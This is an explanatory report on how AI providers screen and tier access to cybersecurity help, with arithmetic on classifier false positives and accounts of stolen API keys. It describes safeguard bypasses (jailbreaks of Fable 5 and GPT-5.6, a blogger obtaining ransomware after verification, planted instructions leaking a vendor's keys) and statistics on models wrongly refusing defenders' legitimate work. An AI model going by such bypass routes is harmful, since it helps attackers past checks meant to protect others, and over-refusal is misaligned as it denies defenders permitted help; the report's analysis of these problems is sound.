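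Diverting a request to a weaker model is better for an honest user than refusing it, and it gives an attacker only what the weaker model would have provided anyway. The user loses some quality. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

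OpenAI can also suspend a customer's access when suspicious activity passes a threshold, under the rules in *Cybersecurity checks* for software that connects directly to its models. If the customer hasn't given each end user a separate label, one analyst's work on a malware sample could lead OpenAI to cut off the whole organisation.

Both companies accept that some of their blocks are mistakes. OpenAI asks users to send its support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. Customers who lose access can ask for it back within a seven-day period. Anthropic takes reports of wrongly blocked requests, and in July it also had an appeal form for its verification programme. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, it wrote that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate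 work by approved ones.

These reports help a provider correct its classifiers, but a hospital trying to remove an intruder tonight gets little from an answer next week. A provider that blocks broadly should offer a quick human review, at least to customers it already knows.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

If attackers are rare, most of the people that even an accurate classifier blocks will be honest. In an invented case, 1,000 of 1,000,000 security sessions are malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of the honest ones. It blocks 950 malicious sessions and 19,980 honest ones, so only about 4.5% of its blocks are right.

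The classifier can still be useful. By the formula in the moral case for precautions, refusing all million sessions would be justified only if an attacker's extra harm were more than 999 times the good a defender does with an answer. The flagged sessions include about 21 honest ones for each malicious one, so refusing only those would be justified if the harm were more than about 21 times the good. A working exploit might well meet that condition, while advice on patching almost certainly wouldn't.

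The result depends heavily on how common attackers are. If one session in a hundred came from an attacker, about 32% of the blocks would be correct. With the original 1,000 attackers, the provider would have to cut its rate of wrong blocks from 2% to just under 0.1% for half of its blocks to be correct.

The provider can also reduce wrong blocks by exempting verified customers from the classifier. Suppose these customers account for 60% of honest sessions, and 50 of the 1,000 malicious sessions also come from verified accounts, perhaps stolen ones. The classifier still catches 95% of the other 950.

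| | Classifier checks everyone | Verified users are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sessions wrongly blocked | 19,980 | 7,992 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 50 | about 98 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 4.5% | about 10% |

The exemption spares 11,988 honest sessions and lets about 48 more malicious ones through, or roughly 250 honest sessions for each additional malicious session. That seems worthwhile for most kinds of help, but the calculation doesn't account for some attackers being more dangerous than others. Those who steal or fake a verified account are probably more capable than average. A real provider would also keep some checks on verified users. OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders keeps monitoring in place and prohibits the most dangerous kinds of help.

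### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A provider can catch more attackers by making its classifier stricter, but the classifier will then block more harmless requests too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argues that the larger margin let it offer the model's other abilities widely, and that many jailbreaks only unlock the harmless requests in the margin.

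Events in June 2026 led Anthropic to block even more requests. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

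Anthropic's own tests make the wider block hard to justify on the basis of harm prevented. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. An attacker would have lost almost nothing by switching to another model, while the block interrupted honest programmers more often. The new classifier may still have been worthwhile if it helped restore access to the model, or if it also stops more dangerous variants of the technique. But a provider that widens its blocks after every embarrassing report will end up refusing much useful work.

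### How often models refuse defenders

Many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI measured part of this problem in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), using an internal test that counted how often each model responded to advanced security requests, such as developing exploit chains, bypassing login checks and gaining higher privileges on a machine.

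GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests. When OpenAI tested it with Daybreak Blue access, which removed the system-level safeguards that screen security requests, it still completed only 2.0%. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

So nearly all the blocking on these requests came from the model's trained refusals, and approving a customer without changing the model made almost no difference. GPT-6 Astra's much larger jump under Daybreak Blue was on a different test, which measured proof-of-concept exploits. Approval may therefore help a tester a great deal with one task and hardly at all with another.

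OpenAI's test uses requests from the offensive end of security work, and some of the refusals were surely right, so it doesn't measure how often models wrongly refuse defenders. One sample prompt asked for a tool to bypass a Mac's password store and decrypt the browser's cookies, which a thief would want at least as much as a security tester. Of the four configurations OpenAI displayed, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three refused.

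A better measure would use requests that experts had judged harmless. OpenAI published one for biology in the GPT-5.6 safety document. GPT-5.4 avoided unnecessary refusals on 69.6% of harmless requests, GPT-5.5 on 91.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 98.9%. Developers can evidently reduce needless refusals greatly, but over the same three models, the share of safe responses to the most dangerous biology requests fell slightly, from 96.1% to 94.3%.

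Average scores can hide a problem that affects one profession. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on a broad set of benchmarks, first letting Opus 4.8 retry whatever Fable refused and then counting every refusal as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Fable must have refused at least 37% of those questions, since Opus then answered that many correctly. Security staff could have the same problem with a model that keeps refusing their requests but seems helpful to almost everyone else.

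Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its classifiers wrongly block security requests more often than some other kinds. If a classifier stops a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic charges for it only in the categories where wrong blocks are rarest. As of September 2026, those were biology, AI development and attempts to copy the model's reasoning. Security was not among them, and Anthropic tells users who make security requests to expect high fallback rates.

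### Why saying "I have permission" proves little

Letting testers state that they have permission is an unreliable way to keep classifiers from wrongly blocking them, because anyone can type that statement. If attackers include it as often as testers do, it doesn't change the odds that a user is an attacker. Once a provider starts answering more requests that include the statement, attackers have good reason to add it, while some honest testers won't know to. The statement could then become slight evidence that the user is an attacker.

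A user's admission of bad intent is much stronger evidence than a claim of good intent, because honest users have little reason to say they mean harm. A provider can sensibly refuse a user who says they want to extort a hospital, and give little weight to a user's claim that the hospital agreed to a security test.

Evidence about who is asking is more useful when it is harder for an attacker to supply. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic lets users of Opus 5 and 5.5 scan source code for vulnerabilities, but may send a request to scan a binary (the finished program, without its source code) to a weaker model. A company usually has the source code of its own software, while an outsider often has only the binary. Having the source code is therefore some evidence that the user is a defender, whether or not Anthropic had that in mind. The evidence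 is weak because anyone can download open-source code, and defenders often need to examine products they bought without the source. Anthropic is also adding signals about how far it can trust an account, which are harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt.

### Attacks made of ordinary requests

An attack with an AI agent usually takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that serious help with hacking requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and designs its safeguards around that estimate. If safeguards have an independent 80% chance of catching each dangerous step, an attacker has about a 0.03% chance of getting five through in a row.

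The chances are not independent if one jailbreak works on every step. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found such universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's security safeguards in every round of pre-launch testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The testers had information that real attackers would lack, though, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI says Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks.

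An attacker may not need a jailbreak if every step looks innocent. Suppose a classifier blocks 2% of innocent-looking requests at random. An attacker who makes 50 of them has a 36% chance of never being blocked. An honest developer who makes 50 has the same chance, so making the classifier stricter would hurt both equally.

OpenAI investigated accounts that were using its models, in Korean, to support malware. The users asked for help with browser extensions, cryptocurrency wallets and a sample privacy policy for an app store. Many of the requests could have come from an ordinary software company. OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared technical traces with its partners. It found no evidence that the models had given the attackers abilities beyond what was already public. Refusing the individual requests would have been a mistake, since most people who ask for a privacy policy want one for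 an honest app. OpenAI had to look at the accounts as a whole to see what the requests were for.

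## Verifying customers and setting access tiers

A provider can check who its customers are before they ask for anything risky, and give more help to those who pass. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this for security work. A hospital's security team can apply to any of them for a model that refuses less, though how much less depends on the access tier the team qualifies for.

### How the programmes grew

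On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI wrote in *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, that it wanted "very few users" to need Trusted Access.

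OpenAI's trusted access programme grew quickly. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse less security work. In May it launched Daybreak, a wider range of security products built on the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*. The present tiers date from 10 August. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models, while Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work. OpenAI reported in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by early September.

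Blue still loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the newer GPT-6.2 models, Blue customers get the same safeguards as everyone else, and only Red changes them.

Anthropic began with two programmes in April 2026. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations direct access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number at about 40. The Cyber Verification Program was open to many more applicants, but it offered one level of access and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced that single level with three tiers, all of which include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing's members move into the highest tier without a new review for the models they already use.

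Google acted later and has kept closer control over access. In July it restricted a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners without publishing its selection criteria (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, 2026). On 2 September it opened the Fairwind Program, which offers a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to organisations it has checked. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counted more than 650 partners.

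### The tiers in December 2026

Many of the security conditions concern stolen accounts. Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a method that a fake login page can't capture, such as a physical key. Single sign-on lets a company control all its staff's access through one login system. An API key, a secret code that lets software use a model on a customer's account, is riskier because anyone who copies it can use it.

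| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Evidence | User limit | Security conditions | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches | Adults on a paid plan; organisations; governments | Identity check for individuals; business check for organisations if requested | None stated | Individuals need a physical security key | None stated |
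| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations | Separate review of eligibility | None stated | Single sign-on | None stated |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo identity document; company details; description of the work | None by default | Two-step sign-in; API keys replaced every seven days; stricter from 15 December | Two days |
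| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | As above, plus proof of professional testing | 75 | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices, background checks, limits on outgoing network traffic | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | As above, plus permission to test such systems and a list of work the tier below blocks | 25 | As above, plus single sign-on and malware protection on devices | No target |
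| Google, Fairwind Program | Authorised attack simulation, reverse engineering, malware analysis | Organisations | Check of security history and ethical record | Internal security teams only | Phishing-resistant sign-in, tracking of employees' use | No target |

The lower tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic cover similar work, and most hospitals would need nothing more. A tester with Defense Access could ask the model whether the flaw in the file-transfer server is real and how serious it is, but would need the tier above to use the model to break into the server. Anthropic tells operators of critical infrastructure that Defense Access suits most of them, and that running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

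Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* has a single access level for all of this work and gives priority to governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. This is simple, but a company that only wants to analyse malware has to pass the same check as one that simulates attacks.

An organisation should apply for access before it needs help, since even a two-day review is slow when an intruder is on the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who said Hugging Face's staff had been unable to use frontier models while responding to the July intrusion. He thought Daybreak Blue fixed that problem, but it does so only for staff who already have approval.

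### How much approval changes

Some tiers can differ less in practice than on paper. In OpenAI's August test of advanced security requests, Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only half a percentage point, to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is reserved for Red, scored 95.0%.

The test, which OpenAI calls the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, measures how often a model answers requests, regardless of how good the answers are. A score of 95.0% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the exploits worked, and a model that answered every request, including those from criminals, would score 100%. OpenAI's announcement omits the number of requests and the share that an honest tester might plausibly make.

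OpenAI's other tests show that a model that refuses less is not always more skilled. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits. But Sol was better at finding and reporting flaws in source code, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on the standard version of ExploitBench, a harder test of writing exploits. A team that moves from Blue to Red therefore gets a model that refuses much less but may do some tasks worse.

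The test requests are mostly for the kind of work Red is meant for, so a hospital analyst who wants help with a suspicious file can learn little from Blue's 2.0% figure. To show how useful Blue is to such analysts, OpenAI would have to publish a similar test for malware analysis and incident response.

Approval can also unlock too much. In the blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (26 April 2026), a security professional described joining the Cyber Verification Program after Claude blocked a question about a feature of Git, a common programming tool. Anthropic approved the application within days but warned that ransomware remained prohibited. The writer then asked for ransomware, published a picture of Claude writing it, and concluded that the restriction was more of a suggestion than a security control.

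This is one person's account from before the present tiers, and it doesn't establish whether the ransomware would have worked. Still, the failure is plausible, because ransomware uses the same encryption and file-handling code as ordinary software, and loosening a classifier for one kind of request may loosen it for similar ones. Anthropic said in July that approval lifted blocks only on dual-use work and that ransomware stayed blocked for everyone. That statement describes the policy, but the blogger complained that the system hadn't followed it. A provider ought to test its prohibitions on approved accounts, where a failure is more serious because fewer other safeguards remain.

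### What each kind of evidence proves

An identity document shows that a person with a certain name exists. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, which shows that the applicant looks like the photograph. OpenAI combines government identity documents with signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These checks don't show what the applicant intends to do. They are more useful after someone misuses the model, because a banned customer can't easily return under another name and the police know whom to look for. That should deter a security tester with a career to lose, but it is less likely to deter a criminal who has bought a stolen identity or lives where the police won't act.

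Company registration shows that a legal entity exists and how old it is, but criminals can register companies too. In 2018 the US Justice Department said the criminal group FIN7 had used a sham security company, Combi Security, to recruit hackers. The company's website advertised penetration testing and named some of the group's victims as clients. A provider relying on a client list should therefore contact some of the clients.

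A tester's certificate, such as the OSCP, shows that a named person has passed an exam in breaking into systems. A dishonest person can pass the exam, and a certificate holder can lend their name to a firm they don't work for. Requiring a certificate helps exclude unskilled criminals, who may have the most to gain from a capable model, but it does much less to exclude skilled ones.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue numbers publicly known flaws and can credit the people who found them. A credit is some evidence of a customer's conduct, because it shows they let at least one flaw become public instead of keeping it for an attack, though they may have kept others. Credits are also getting easier to earn as models get better at finding flaws. An attacker could earn one by using a widely available model to find a minor flaw in an obscure program and then reporting it.

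In bug-bounty programmes, companies pay outsiders who report flaws under agreed rules. A researcher's record of payments shows that several companies found their reports useful, perhaps over many years, and is hard to fake. But the researcher may work under a pseudonym, so the provider has to check that the applicant owns the bounty account. Anthropic also accepts a company's record of running a bounty programme if the company has its own red team. A company that has run a paid programme for at least a year probably takes security seriously, but that isn't evidence about the people on its red team.

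None of these documents shows that the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test. A redacted contract from an earlier job comes closest, since it suggests that some owner once trusted the firm. Anthropic asks government red teams and companies with their own red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The confirmation is only a promise, but an applicant who breaks it can't plausibly claim to have misunderstood the rule.

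Asking for more evidence excludes more attackers but also more honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. If 95% of the honest applicants and half of the attackers might pass an identity check, the provider would approve 9,405 honest people and 50 attackers. If it also required a certificate and proof of past work, perhaps 40% of the honest applicants and 2% of the attackers would pass, so it would approve 3,960 honest people and 2 attackers. The stricter rule would exclude 48 more attackers and 5,445 more honest applicants, or about 113 honest applicants for each attacker. That is far too many for access to malware analysis but could be acceptable for a model that writes working exploits, which is the best argument for having several tiers instead of one.

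### A twelve-person firm applies

A penetration-testing firm with twelve employees and no accreditation might want Red Team Access because Claude keeps refusing to write exploits. Anthropic accepts any one of four proofs from testing firms, provided it is in the firm's own name: a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), authority to assign CVE numbers, or a recent CVE credit. The CVE credit is the best one for this firm to check first, because it may already have one if a tester has recently found a flaw and the public record names the firm.

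If it has none of the four, it can use Anthropic's route for smaller firms, which requires all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The applicant can use its own website as the public information. For the certificates, it should link to the issuers' registers, because Anthropic usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. A single CVE credit can replace all four items, which seems odd because the credit may show only that one employee once found one flaw.

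One of the firm's administrators submits a single application from an account on an Enterprise or API plan, giving the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also needs a photo identity document. They can't edit or withdraw the application once it's submitted, so an incorrect name or a broken link may delay the firm.

The firm may find it harder to meet the security conditions than to provide the evidence. It has to attest that it uses phishing-resistant sign-in and company email accounts, controls its testers' devices, limits outgoing network traffic and runs background checks. A small firm whose testers use their own laptops would have to buy new ones. Twelve testers fit within the limit of 75, but the firm can add only people on the team it named in the application.

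Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though decisions were taking longer in December because of high demand. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it receives that tier while it waits. Its testers could then use Claude to analyse malware and check whether a flaw is real, but they would still have to write exploits themselves or use another model. Approval also covers only the firm's own systems at first, so the firm would need further approval before using Claude for client work, which is presumably all of its business.

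If Anthropic refuses, the firm keeps any lower tier it has earned and can apply again after seven days. Applying with the same documents would probably be pointless, but the firm could wait until its registration is a year old, pay for another tester to take an examination, or ask a client for a reference. Other factors are harder to change. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where somebody could divert the technology or force a customer to hand over access.

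The firm could also try other providers. OpenAI reserves Red for organisations, and its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes security services offered to outsiders, so Red wouldn't cover the firm's client work. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes a separate programme for security partners. Google would check the firm's history and ethical record, but it tells applicants to start with their Google Cloud account team, which is awkward for a firm that isn't a customer.

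### Independent researchers

All the tiers for offensive work exclude people who apply on their own. A freelance researcher can get Blue or Defense Access but not Red, Red Team Access or a place in Fairwind. When OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August, it said both were available to approved individuals. By December it was accepting only organisations for Red, although some individuals still had access as an exception. Because Blue no longer changes the safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models, most freelancers can't use OpenAI's newest models for work that the ordinary safeguards block.

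Providers have reasons to treat individuals differently, because an employer can run background checks, control the computers and notice when a tester starts behaving strangely. But many independent researchers have long public records of reporting flaws, and some are easier to judge than a new company with little more than a website. Providers could let an established bug-bounty platform or a software maker vouch for them. OpenAI says it is working to bring looser safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to Blue, which would help.

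Individuals also have little protection against mistakes. In *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak*, OpenAI admitted that a technical problem in its verification process had removed some people's Blue access, and asked them to apply again. One of them wrote on the company's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, that they had reapplied after more than a month with approved access and were found ineligible. Support staff told the user that the earlier approval couldn't be restored and the new result couldn't be changed.

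The first approval may have been the mistake, and OpenAI may have good reasons for the second decision. The user can't find out, because OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind a decision, and they can't overrule it either. Secrecy makes some sense, since a detailed explanation would help attackers pass next time. But a second person could review the case without disclosing the method, and someone whose income depends on this access should get at least that review.

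### Poorer defenders and poorer countries

Meeting the conditions costs money. An individual needs a paid plan and, at OpenAI, a physical security key. Certificates and accreditations are expensive, and two of the three accreditations Anthropic gives as examples, CHECK and FedRAMP 3PAO, belong to British and American government schemes. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Someone defending a hospital in a poor country may therefore find it harder to get approval than a well-funded company that already has good security.

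Both companies have responded with subsidies. On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, and aimed to have customers use the subsidised access within six months. Priority customers include water systems, electricity operators, local governments and small banks. The programme starts in the United States, and OpenAI said it intended to expand to partner countries in the following weeks. Most of the commitment is access to OpenAI's own products, so it costs the company less than $1 billion and may bring it new customers.

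Anthropic has put more emphasis on software that everybody uses. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. In October, Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help protect industrial systems such as power grids. The scans avoid much of the problem with vetting, because a hospital in a country where nobody qualifies for an access tier still benefits if a volunteer fixes the software it runs and the hospital installs the fix.

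Anthropic also argues that the risk is highest when a user can prompt a model directly and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert. Its Enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their code but can't ask it for an exploit. Products like this should reach many defenders who would never pass a check for Red Team Access. They are a poor substitute for direct access for penetration testers, who have to direct the model at a particular system.

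### Who decides who is a defender

OpenAI wrote in April that it wasn't practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and more automated decisions. Axios reported that Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, said nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity".

OpenAI's rules don't fully match this. Among other factors, it considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity. Assessing that ability takes judgement, and a famous company can probably demonstrate it more easily. Anthropic makes fewer claims to neutrality and reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion, but it publishes a much more exact list of documents, so a small firm can predict its chances better. Google publishes the least about what counts as a good record.

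The blogger who obtained ransomware compared these checks with those at banks, which verify a customer's identity, learn what normal activity looks like for that customer, and examine high-risk customers more closely. The comparison holds for the method but not for the authority behind it. Legislators require banks to make these checks and regulators supervise them, whereas AI providers mostly write their own rules and judge their own decisions. A customer refused by one bank can also usually find another that offers much the same service, but only a few companies have frontier models.

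Providers also have a commercial interest in whom they approve. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security products, so a rival security company may need a competitor's approval to use the best models. Approval is also a selling point for the companies that receive it. Anthropic's acceptance of the security company ArmorCode in August became a news story (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Organisations must go through their OpenAI account representative to get Daybreak Red, and through Google's cloud sales organisation to apply for Fairwind.

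These arrangements create a conflict of interest, but they don't prove that anyone has been treated unfairly. OpenAI says that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access, but large customers could still get quicker or friendlier treatment. Providers could reduce suspicion of favoritism by keeping sales staff out of access decisions and publishing approval rates for small and large applicants.

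### The US government and the highest tier

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth "in collaboration with the US government". This tier covers attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks, where a mistake could harm many people. A government may know about an applicant's links to a hostile intelligence service that don't show up in the applicant's documents. Government involvement also partly answers the complaint that private companies alone decide who counts as a defender.

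Applicants outside the United States face a different problem. A foreign electricity company that wants its red team to use Claude at this level has to let the US government help vet it, and may have to describe systems that its own government considers sensitive. The US government might also refuse for trade or diplomatic reasons. Anthropic is cautious about customers because a government could compel them to give up access. Foreign customers have a similar reason to worry about Anthropic, since US export controls already led it to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June.

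Anthropic replies that it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it had also said it wanted future expansions to include organisations overseas. The tier is also small by design, and most operators of critical infrastructure don't need it.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about government customers. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because it worries that they will pass capabilities on or use them for other purposes. OpenAI lists defence and law-enforcement organisations among its approved Daybreak customers. A police force may use the same model to protect its own network and to break into a suspect's phone, so knowing who the customer is helps the provider even less than usual to predict what it will do. The provider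 should expect better evidence from such a customer than a government letterhead, and should ask which teams will have access and what they are allowed to attack.

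## Keeping control after approval

A provider that stops checking customers after approving them will eventually help someone it never approved, because each approval relies on evidence from when the customer applied. Afterwards, a thief may copy the customer's API key, a tester may change jobs and keep a working login, or the customer may let its own clients use its access. Testers and AI agents may also go beyond the approved scope of the work.

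### What a thief gets from an API key

Companies sometimes publish an API key by accident in an app or in public source code, and criminals search these places systematically. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a thief can resell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's. The free computing matters more with agents than with a chatbot, because several agents working for days can run up a large bill.

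In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a program that found exposed keys, checked which ones worked and spread requests across them, so each owner's account mixed legitimate work with part of the attack. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included party donor and member records and student applications, some from children. The hacktivist then published a search service on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

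Stricter checks on applicants wouldn't have stopped this person, who could use other people's accounts without applying. Such checks may even make some thefts more attractive, because a verified customer's key can come with looser safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, so the thieves it caught were using less capable ones. But an unauthorised group reportedly got into Mythos during its restricted release (Machine Herald, 2026, citing TechCrunch).

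Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took AI keys during their break-ins. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The victim of one break-in can therefore be billed for the AI used in the next. The victim may also be the first suspect, and if the provider closes its account, its security staff lose the model just when they need it.

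Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who moved from attacking hotel-booking and financial companies to attacking the AI industry. This person planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment, which then exposed the vendor's keys for several providers' models. The criminal immediately switched to those keys and kept attacking, and a further campaign from the same machines hit about thirty AI companies in four days. The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed, and the criminal never got into Anthropic's own systems.

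That failure is reassuring, but a provider's outside vendors and testers need the same protection as its own staff. Anthropic says other groups have looked for restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. The same criminal also lured people to copies of identity-check pages, where they completed the genuine check for another service, and then took over the verified session. A better identity check wouldn't have helped much, because the people and their documents were real.

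Many stolen keys go to fraudulent resellers, who offer cheap access to a model and replace each key when its allowance runs out. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold customers discounted "Claude" access that actually led to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers, so an honest programmer looking for a discount could have their account used by someone else.

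### Controls on keys, people and networks

Providers have a control for most of these failures, though each control leaves a gap.

| What goes wrong | Main controls | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies an API key | Short-lived credentials; approved network addresses | An intruder uses the model from inside the customer's network |
| Someone steals a password | Physical security keys | Malware takes over a session after the user signs in |
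| An employee leaves | Company accounts; single sign-on; limits on users | The customer forgets to remove the employee |
| Looser safeguards reach the wrong staff or software | Separate workspaces; access off by default | An approved employee shares access |
| A customer sells its access | Ban on resale; separate approval for client work | The customer conceals the sale |
| Work goes beyond its scope | Limits on outgoing traffic; models trained to respect scope; monitoring | The customer gives the model a false scope |

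Short-lived credentials would have hurt the ShinyHunters affiliates badly. A seven-day key stolen at a random point in its life works for another three and a half days on average, far less than three weeks. The hacktivist would have suffered less, because they could have replaced expired keys for as long as companies kept exposing new ones. A provider can run the same search for exposed keys and disable any it finds.

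Anthropic goes further for its verified customers. From 15 December 2026, the lowest verified tier, Defense Access, will no longer allow long-lived keys. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic already requires customers to turn API keys off through its developer console. It recommends that the customer's software prove its identity and receive temporary credentials instead, so that there is no lasting key for anyone to publish by mistake. These rules apply only within the verification programme, so an ordinary customer can still leave a long-lived key in an app.

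OpenAI has required a physical security key for every individual Daybreak account since 1 September, according to The Next Web. A key protects against fake login pages but not against the malware in Anthropic's reseller cases. That malware stole sessions from people who had already signed in, and kept stealing new ones after the victims reset their accounts. This is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that offensive teams use devices their employer controls.

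GPT-6 Cyber, the security model OpenAI released in November 2026, accepts API requests only from approved networks by default (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). This is probably the best single defence against a thief like the hacktivist, because a key copied from public code won't work from the thief's own computer. It does little against an intruder already inside the customer's network. It also inconveniences testers who travel or work at a client's office, which may be why OpenAI applies it to its most dangerous models first.

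Limits on users keep the number of valuable accounts down. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, the console counts every administrator towards the limit. If a customer goes over, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. That is harsh, but it gives the customer a reason to remove people who no longer need access. The provider can't tell when a tester resigns, so the employer has to remove their access. Single sign-on makes this easier, since closing one company account can end access to everything connected to it.

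Both companies also keep looser safeguards away from a customer's ordinary software. Anthropic doesn't let console customers attach them to the default workspace, and advises keeping each tier in its own workspace or role. OpenAI has administrators turn Daybreak on for particular projects or groups, and it must then also be switched on for the request. If a hospital follows these rules, a key stolen from its public appointment chatbot won't unlock help with exploits. Anthropic's Team plan is an exception. Approval there covers every user, so a small hospital on that plan would give its receptionists the same access as its security staff.

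### Work for clients

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit ordinary approval to internal work, but they make different exceptions for firms that serve clients.

Anthropic reviews each service a firm wants to offer clients, even if the firm already has a tier. The firm applies again, explaining how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer has to sign off. In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude, review the results and give the client only finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. It aims to decide in about a week. It may remove a firm that serves clients without approval.

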